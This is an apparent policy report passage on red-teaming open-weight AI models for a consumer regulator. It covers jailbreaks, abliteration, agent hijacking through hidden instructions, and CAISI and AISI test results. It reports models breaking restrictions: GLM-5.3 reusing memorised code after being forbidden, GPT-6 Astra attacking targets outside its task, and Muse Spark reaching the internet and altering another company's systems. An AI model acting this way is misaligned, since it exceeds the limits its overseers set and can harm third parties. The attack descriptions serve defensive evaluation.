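Developers deal with this by training a series of models of increasing size. *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026) recommends the same approach, because the trend across the series gives people confidence that an expensive final run will work. The officials could train a few sizes themselves, predict how the next one will perform, and check the prediction against the result. They would then know to ask a developer what it predicted before its largest run and where the finished model differed.

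## Testing safeguards by attacking open models

The same model can fail 1% or 40% of a safety test, depending on how many times the testers try each request and how strictly they mark the answers. The consumer regulator's three officials have the resources to run the fine-tuning attacks in their study of 20 open models, but they have to decide on the number of tries and the marking standard before they start. Staff at CAISI, the US government's AI institute, have made similar choices in a series of tests of Chinese open-weight models.

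### Designing the test

A red-teaming exercise starts by defining the threat: who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and with how much skill and money. A consumer regulator might worry about a fraudster with no technical training who wants fake refund notices in several languages. He can copy a trick from a web forum or download a model that someone else has altered, but he can't fine-tune one himself. He needs text that would fool a customer, so a general account of how refund scams work wouldn't help him.

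The officials then write perhaps 100 requests the fraudster might make and state the criminal purpose in each. CAISI also stated the criminal purpose in its set of 30 requests about cyberattacks, because a security engineer could innocently ask many of the same questions as a criminal. A model that refuses all 30 could still comply with almost 10% of similar requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. The officials should also include harmless requests, such as a shop's genuine refund notice, to catch a model that refuses everything.

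Before attacking a model, testers put the requests to the unaltered version to get a baseline. They also need to check that the model is running properly, because a wrong setting can look like a weakness. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined an open model from a Chinese company, CAISI first reproduced two of the developer's published scores. The model's mathematics results were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

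Trying many settings can also make the best attack look more successful than it is. If 40 versions of an attack all have a true success rate of 20%, the best will typically score about 29% on 100 requests by luck. CAISI avoids this in its hijacking tests by choosing the best attack on one set of examples and measuring it on another. The officials could do the same by splitting their requests in half.

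### Attempts and marking

Here is an example with invented numbers. The model refuses 60 of the 100 requests however often anyone asks. Another 30 sometimes get through, and the last ten often do. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the share of all 100 requests that succeed at least once under three marking rules.

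| What counts as a success | p for the 30 | p for the ten | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything except a refusal | 20% | 80% | 14% | 37% | 40% |
| A full answer | 5% | 50% | 6.5% | 22% | 40% |
| A full answer that a fraudster could use unchanged | 1% | 10% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 29% |

A developer could honestly report 1.3% and a critic 40%. Which number matters should depend on the threat. Someone with a downloaded model can keep trying for hours, paying only for computing, while the operator of a closed service may suspend an attacker's account after a few attempts.

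Testers also can't calculate the later columns from a single pass. Putting the average success rate of 6.5% into the formula gives 49% for ten attempts instead of 22%, because the formula then treats every request as equally likely to succeed.

One hundred attempts at 100 requests produce 10,000 answers, so testers usually have another language model mark them. Its mistakes distort the result more when each request is tried many times. If it wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as full answers, this adds less than a percentage point to the result with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts, about 38 of the 60 requests that the model always refuses will show at least one false success, raising the result from 40% to 78%. The officials can fix this by reading every answer marked as a success, about 740 in this example. They should also read a sample of the others to see what the marker missed.

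Two officials should mark the same sample separately to test the rule itself. If each marks 10% of the answers as successes, they would agree on 82% of the sample by chance. An actual agreement of 90% therefore falls to 0.44 after the adjustment for guessing used for CORE scores, which suggests that the rule is too vague.

CAISI scores compliance and useful detail separately, because a model can comply without giving a useful answer. On CAISI's cyber requests, the best jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI's biology test doesn't check whether answers are accurate, so a detailed but wrong answer would still score highly.

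Marking only a model's final answers can also hide how it reached them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests of GLM-5.2's successor by the security company Irregular, which asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In other tests, Irregular forbade the model to output memorised code, but it repeatedly did so and still reached the right answer.

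### What each kind of attack reveals

Prompting attacks show what a person with little skill could get from the model as released. They also work on closed models, so testers can use them to compare open and closed models. Resisting these attacks is only weak evidence that a model is safe, since a developer can train its model to resist jailbreaks that are already public.

Fine-tuning a model or changing its weights in other ways shows how much effort it takes to remove the model's refusals and what the model can do without them. These attacks matter most for open models.

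In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. CAISI explains that agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside material as one combined input, so an attacker can pass off outside material as the developer's instructions. The test shows whether the agent keeps to its user's task and how much damage it can do if it doesn't. The victim is the user, so a consumer regulator may care more about a shopping assistant that gives away a customer's password than about a chatbot that explains a scam.

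The study of 20 models can't test for hijacking because the models in it have no tools. The officials would need a simulated workspace like CAISI's, which contains invented emails, calendar entries and documents.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights. This is plausible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but it can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are closed.

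TechRepublic reports that the DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of malicious requests that used public jailbreaks, and the American models with 5% to 12%. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that in the hijacking tests, attackers could make DeepSeek's V3.1 send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

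The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and declared America the winner. CAISI also said that DeepSeek lagged on cost, but Cybernews points out that this rested on comparing the very large V3.1 with the much smaller GPT-5-mini. CAISI chose this pair because the two performed similarly. Comparing the cost of similarly performing models is a fair way to choose a product, but it doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. These criticisms don't make the jailbreak and hijacking rates wrong, and the gaps in those rates are too large for small differences in scoring to explain.

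CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 has more detailed results on safeguards. Staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings and an 8-bit version, which Z.ai seems to offer its users. They compared the model's safeguards with those of GPT-5.5, three versions of Anthropic's Opus and two Chinese open models.

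GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models had. It refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI had 31 public hijacking attacks to choose from, and none worked on it. A program that searches for new attacks on each model was more successful. GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than the other open models did, but not for as long as the American ones. CAISI ran this test with only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from differences between the tests.

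The model's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI described the task. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. A defender might set the same kind of task, so a regulator has to decide in advance whether helping counts as a failure. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

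The main objection to these comparisons is that CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outside filters switched on and the Chinese models without any. CAISI chose this setup because it matches what people get when they use the American services or run the Chinese weights themselves. The result is useful to a company choosing between those options, but it doesn't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse. An American open-weight model would have helped separate the effect of the filters from that of the training, but the safeguard tests didn't include one.

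Outsiders can't fully check the results either, because CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard tests private. Even a public test can give different figures for the same model. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24%.

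That joint assessment tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and reached step 17 on average. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks at most.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests of the model on 30 October. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's.

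### What remains without the safeguards

CAISI describes its safeguard results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, because it tested only prompting. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's refusals. In 2024, NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of its report on open models, cited an experiment that removed refusals from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance.

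In a more recent Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. A false cover story worked in 64% of tests. Altering the weights of a copy to weaken its refusals, a technique called abliteration, worked in 100%. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on, although nobody outside Anthropic could try altering Claude's weights.

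According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026), the alteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400. At Lambda's price for an eight-chip machine, the same computing time would cost nearly $8,800. The altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests in three public tests. Its scientific ability stayed the same, and some of its cyber scores fell by only a few percent.

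Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for tighter rules on AI, so independent confirmation of its result would be valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* finds the result unsurprising because altered copies of open models are already common online. It adds that running this one at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing. That requirement would deter the refund fraudster, but not a well-funded criminal group. The greater danger from the fraudster is his use of an altered small model, which he can download for free.

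According to Tom's Hardware, the official version of GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models did. An official who stopped at the baseline test would think they were equally safe. After seeing the refusals disappear, the official would ask what else could prevent someone from using the model to commit a crime. The model may lack the dangerous knowledge because the developer filtered the training data, as in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, or it may not be capable enough to help. The criminal may also still face obstacles outside the model, such as a bank's fraud checks or, as NTIA notes for biological weapons, the need for a laboratory and the skill to use it.

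The officials should therefore ask the developer of an open model for capability results from a copy without refusals. CAISI's reports don't include these results because CAISI left the trained refusals in place. Refusal rates still matter for the many businesses that use a model without modifying it.

Closed models' safeguards can fail as well. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises an OpenAI statement, reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI's fixes reached every user, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks of its closed model Fable 5, and points out that there is no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak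 is. A regulator that hears a closed model has been "jailbroken" should ask what the attackers got out of it and whether the method still works.

### The White House testing programme

In August 2026 the White House told leading developers that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. The programme comes from a June executive order directing national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. According to Nextgov/FCW, the government can test a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its wider release.

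The White House has not published the rules, and it had not explained the exclusion of open models when Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* appeared. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, which would make a review fairly ineffective, and the exemption may encourage American companies to release more open models to compete with China's. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supports the second aim. He also argues that formal regulation would be outdated within 48 hours and that government and companies should exchange information flexibly instead.

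MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, blames the exclusion of open-weight models from the review partly on lobbying by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that model less strictly just because more people will be able to use it.

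He is less convincing when he says that distillation can remove a closed model's safeguards too. Distillation trains a second model on the first one's answers, so the closed model keeps its safeguards. The argument that testing is pointless has a bigger weakness, which is that the programme measures what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that measurement is still useful after the refusals are removed. If anything, it matters more for an open model, because the capability remains when the refusals are gone. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also wants governments to weigh the benefits of open models.

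Testing open models wouldn't require banning them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading American companies regularly release open models after the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, antitrust law would let the companies cooperate on security. A proposal in Just Security calls for government standards for testing both open and closed models for jailbreaks and hijacking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could write these standards but couldn't make them binding.

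Despite the exclusion, government staff can still test open models after release, and CAISI's work on GLM-5.3 came the month after the decision. But they start late, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the weights came out. By then, staff can only use a bad result to warn businesses and the companies that host the model.

Staff can sometimes start before a model's weights are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before releasing its weights, and the British and American institutes published their assessment four days before Moonshot's deadline for the release. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An agency could use this time if it already had its requests, marking rules and approved computer.

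Even a programme that covered open models would do little to help the consumer regulator, because the tests are classified and concern cyberattacks. The regulator's officials would still have to test for refund fraud themselves.

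## How closely open models track closed frontier systems

On most recent measures, the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released three to seven months earlier. A closed product also includes filters, account checks and other software that nobody can download. Both differences affect how much the consumer regulator's three officials can learn about the closed chatbots consumers use by studying open models.

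### Epoch AI's estimate of the lag

Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it picked the open model with the highest score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The average lag was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

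Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was "not significantly better." Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time from a random resample of the results, and the open model passed if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag would have been six months, two months longer. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so under the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

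Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, partly because companies don't always release their most capable closed models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. However, testers who reach an open model through a hosting company may get a worse version than the developer's own, which would exaggerate the gap.

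### The lag in cybersecurity

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares the cyber capabilities of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those of earlier closed models.

The study included 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the eight hardest required at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

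AISI also tested models on simulated networks. One test was the 32-step attack on a company that AISI later gave to Kimi K3, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in cybersecurity. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

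AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's figures, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. AISI warns readers against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and against assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

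Several newer estimates are available. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and counts back from each open model to the first public closed model that matched it.

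| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open models on many benchmarks | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on 15 benchmarks | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models on furniture photographs | About 7 months |
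| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 3 months |

None of these figures measures fraud or manipulation, which the consumer regulator cares about most. A model that is six months behind at hacking could match the leading models at writing a fake refund notice, or be further behind at maintaining a false identity through a long conversation.

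The date of an estimate also matters, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a forecast that the gap could widen to nine months, now that the US has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. The December figure gives this forecast little support so far.

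### What a few months can hide

A lag in months can understate the difference in ability. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports came with a gap of 8 index points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the best closed models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress.

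The two figures differ partly because closed models sometimes jump ahead suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. Suppose an open model had matched the best closed model the day before such a jump. Two days later, Epoch's method would put the open model only a couple of days behind, although it might need most of a year to catch up.

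On the Artificial Analysis index, open models stayed about three months behind closed ones during 2026, but the gap in points doubled. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at the time, while the best closed model scored 60. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, which probably explains some of the increase.

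CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show where the gap lies.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
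| Hard security puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

An official who looked only at the mathematics and science scores would think that GLM-5.2 had caught up. Those tests have become too easy to separate strong models. CAISI combines its results with a formula that psychologists developed for human exams:

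probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Under this formula, a given difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Suppose one model has ten times the odds of another. On a very easy task, the two might succeed 99.9% and 99.0% of the time, which looks like a tie. On a task where the stronger model succeeds 80% of the time, the weaker one succeeds only 29% of the time.

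Long tasks widen the gap because an error at any step can end the attempt. A model with 99% accuracy per step would finish a 32-step task in 72% of attempts, while one with 95% accuracy would finish in 19%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but tests also show a wider gap on long tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable American models reached step 28.5 of the simulated company attack on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one. On ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

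The gap between open and closed models hardly matters for some harms. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which argues that models should be judged by whether they are good enough for the job. RedMonk thinks open models reached that point for general work between April and July 2026. A fake refund notice takes far less skill than most of that work. If an open model already writes convincing ones, a better closed model adds little, and the officials can reasonably expect any leading chatbot to be able to write them too.

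### The lag of affordable models

Estimates of the lag are usually for the best open model, which a small team may not be able to run. The same @IT article calls Kimi K3 too large to run locally in practice. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. At the recent rate of progress, a one-year lag is 14 index points. The estimate is old. It also describes only the best small model at a given time, so most of the 20 models in the consumer regulator's study will be further behind.

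Licences and national rules also limit which models a regulator can use. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence, but the licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial use. An American agency whose policy excludes Chinese models would have to start with Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka found to be the best American open model in December 2026. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

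Waiting for computing time adds to the lag. If a team chooses a model that is four months behind and then spends five months getting an allocation on the American pilot, the model may be nine months behind by the time the main study starts. The team would do better to specify the size and type of model in its proposal and choose the newest suitable one when the study begins.

Weak results from an unaided small model don't rule out serious harm by someone who knows how to guide it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about known software flaws. The model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40.

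### What a download leaves out

Customers of a closed service use the model through several layers of software and rules. The outermost layer is usually a set of filters that screen requests and answers. To measure what closed models could do, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters switched off. The public never gets those versions. Officials can put their own filter around an open model to learn how filters fail, but it won't be the filter that OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

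Filters also block people with legitimate requests. According to @IT, the model-sharing company Hugging Face asked closed models for help when hackers attacked it. The models' safeguards made them refuse, so Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's open GLM models instead. A study of open models alone would miss this problem.

Developers of closed models can also monitor accounts and ban people who misuse them, but AISI points out that nobody can do this for every copy of a public model. A ban limits how many attempts an attacker can make, which lowers their chance of success unless they can open another account. The regulator needs to ask the developer how quickly it acts on misuse, because experiments on a downloaded model can't show this.

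Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A team that runs an open model can read all of it, which helps when the model does something odd. Closed services often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, partly to stop competitors from training on it. The written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why a model gave its answer, but officials used to having it should still ask for it when they investigate a closed system.

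Much of a model's behaviour comes from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after pre-training. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same pre-trained model and expanded only the post-training for GLM-5.3. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's own results, in which the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of software work, and from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's tests support the claim of a real improvement, since GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of a set of hard tasks and GLM-5.2 did so in none.

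The downloaded weights contain the result of post-training but not the examples or rewards that produced it. Developers of closed models don't publish their examples or rewards either. Officials therefore can't assume that an open model will behave like a closed one of similar size and design.

Companies also keep some models internal or share them with only a few outsiders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders at first, according to Fasano and colleagues. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. Open models therefore probably lag the best existing system by longer than any figure in the table, and outsiders can't measure that lag.

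### The effect of the harness and the computing budget

The harness alone can change a result more than several months of progress can. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier moves.

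The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, and the foundation treats its score of 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The other score is a better guide to what a customer with OpenAI's tools can achieve. A regulator that wraps a closed model in simple software could badly underestimate the product. CAISI has noticed a smaller effect of this kind in its own SWE-Bench Verified scores, which tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and computing limits.

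Test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task, matters just as much. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarises AISI's tests of seven leading models from March 2026 on the 32-step company attack. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average in ordinary runs and 15.6 when AISI let it run longer. Its best run reached step 22. The best model from 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two steps.

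*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports an even larger effect for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers raised the limit to 10 million tokens and reran the tasks it had failed, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The task length for leading models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the higher limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress. That is longer than the lag between open and closed models in the table. Some of the gain may be luck, because rerunning only the failed tasks can't lower the model's score.

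A fair comparison therefore needs equal budgets, and the team has to decide whether to measure them in tokens or money. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at the company attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds, rather than getting stuck at the same step every time.

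### Mechanisms that carry over

Findings about how a technique works are the most likely to hold for closed systems, because most language models share a basic design and training stages. Two experiments described earlier tested both open and closed models. Fine-tuning on a few hostile examples weakened refusals in the open Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, and this held for Pythia, Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The benefit of a larger computing budget also appears in both kinds of model.

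These closed models are now old. A mechanism studied in an open model is also relevant to a closed one only if the closed model's developer uses the same method. An official who has studied data filtering in an open model knows what filtering can and can't do, but not whether a particular closed developer filtered its data or whether its service blocks the fine-tuning examples that would weaken refusals.

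### Failures and attacks that often carry over

Open and closed models often show the same kinds of failure. In the tests that Help Net Security described, the open GLM-5.3 kept using memorised code after the testers had forbidden it. In AISI's tests, the closed GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the limits of its task. Both models broke a restriction while pursuing a goal, so a regulator that sees this in one model has good reason to look for it in others.

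Models differ in their weaknesses. Hijacking attacks often worked on DeepSeek's V3.1, for example, but none of the public ones that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. Some failures also require a certain level of ability. An 8-billion-parameter model that can't complete an attack will never complete one against the wrong target, but that doesn't show that a stronger model won't.

Research on jailbreaks has had similar results. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a program to search for attacks on small open models and then tried those attacks on closed ones. The attacks worked on most harmful requests to GPT-3.5 but on only about 2% of those to Claude 2. They may have worked better on GPT-3.5 because the developers of Vicuna, one of the open models, had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

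*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), a more recent study, supports that explanation. It tested 33 attacks on 20 open models. An attack was more likely to work on a second model if it was strong on the first and if the two models processed ordinary text in similar ways. Training one model on another's harmless answers made more attacks carry over between them. Attacks that asked the model to play a character carried over far more often than those that used ciphers.

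The officials can use these findings to choose which attacks to try on a closed service. The best candidates are plain-language attacks that work on several unrelated open models. A failed attack would be weak evidence that the closed model itself is resistant, since the service's filters may have blocked it.

### Measured rates

An attack's success rate on an open model seldom carries over to a closed one. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, the attacks that usually worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against Claude, so an official who had applied GLM-5.3's rate to Claude would have greatly overestimated Claude's vulnerability to them. An official could just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a low rate on a well-trained open model is weak evidence that a careless developer's closed model would resist the same attacks.

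Test results can change even when the weights stay the same. CAISI cautions that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service or another host could give different results from its own, especially for safeguards and security. The measured gap between two models can also depend on which test of an ability is used. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a closed model announced about four months earlier. On Barry's broader cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. ExploitBench is public, so Z.ai may have tuned the model for that kind of task.

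The officials should therefore publish a rate only for the exact model, harness and budget they tested. To get a figure for a closed chatbot, they have to test it directly. They could take the ten most effective attacks from their study, try each on 100 requests through an ordinary customer account and mark the 1,000 answers by the same rules. That would measure the product consumers get, including its filters. The result would apply only until the developer changed the product, and the developer could end the testing by suspending the account.

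### GPT-6 Astra without its filters

Answering some questions about a closed model requires its developer's help. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim by corrupting software the victim relies on. Nobody had asked it to attack, and the targets were outside the limits of its task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

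A tester with a customer account could not have repeated the experiment. Customers had no access before the release, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The filters might have stopped the model before it went too far. An open model could have revealed the same kind of failure but not how often Astra would fail this way, since the rate differed almost fivefold between two models from the same company.

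A regulator also can't infer from the 29.2% how often Astra would do this when customers use it. To measure that, AISI would need to repeat the test with the filters on and with the tools customers use. The difference between the two results would show how much protection the filters provide, which a regulator can't measure through either a download or a customer account.

AISI depends on OpenAI's cooperation for such tests. The European AI Office could demand similar access under the AI Act, while the consumer regulator would probably have to ask an institute for help. The regulator could develop a set of fraud requests and marking rules on an open model, then ask CAISI to include them the next time a developer provides a version without filters.

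## Whether practice improves regulation, and other ways to gain it

Nobody seems to have measured whether officials regulate AI better after they have trained or attacked a model. The nearest evidence comes from trials of other kinds of training, some of which changed the choices officials made, and from Ofcom, which tests AI products but has published little that connects a test to a formal decision. The case for practice therefore rests mainly on reasoning, and a regulator should weigh practice against other ways of getting the same expertise.

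### Trials of training for officials

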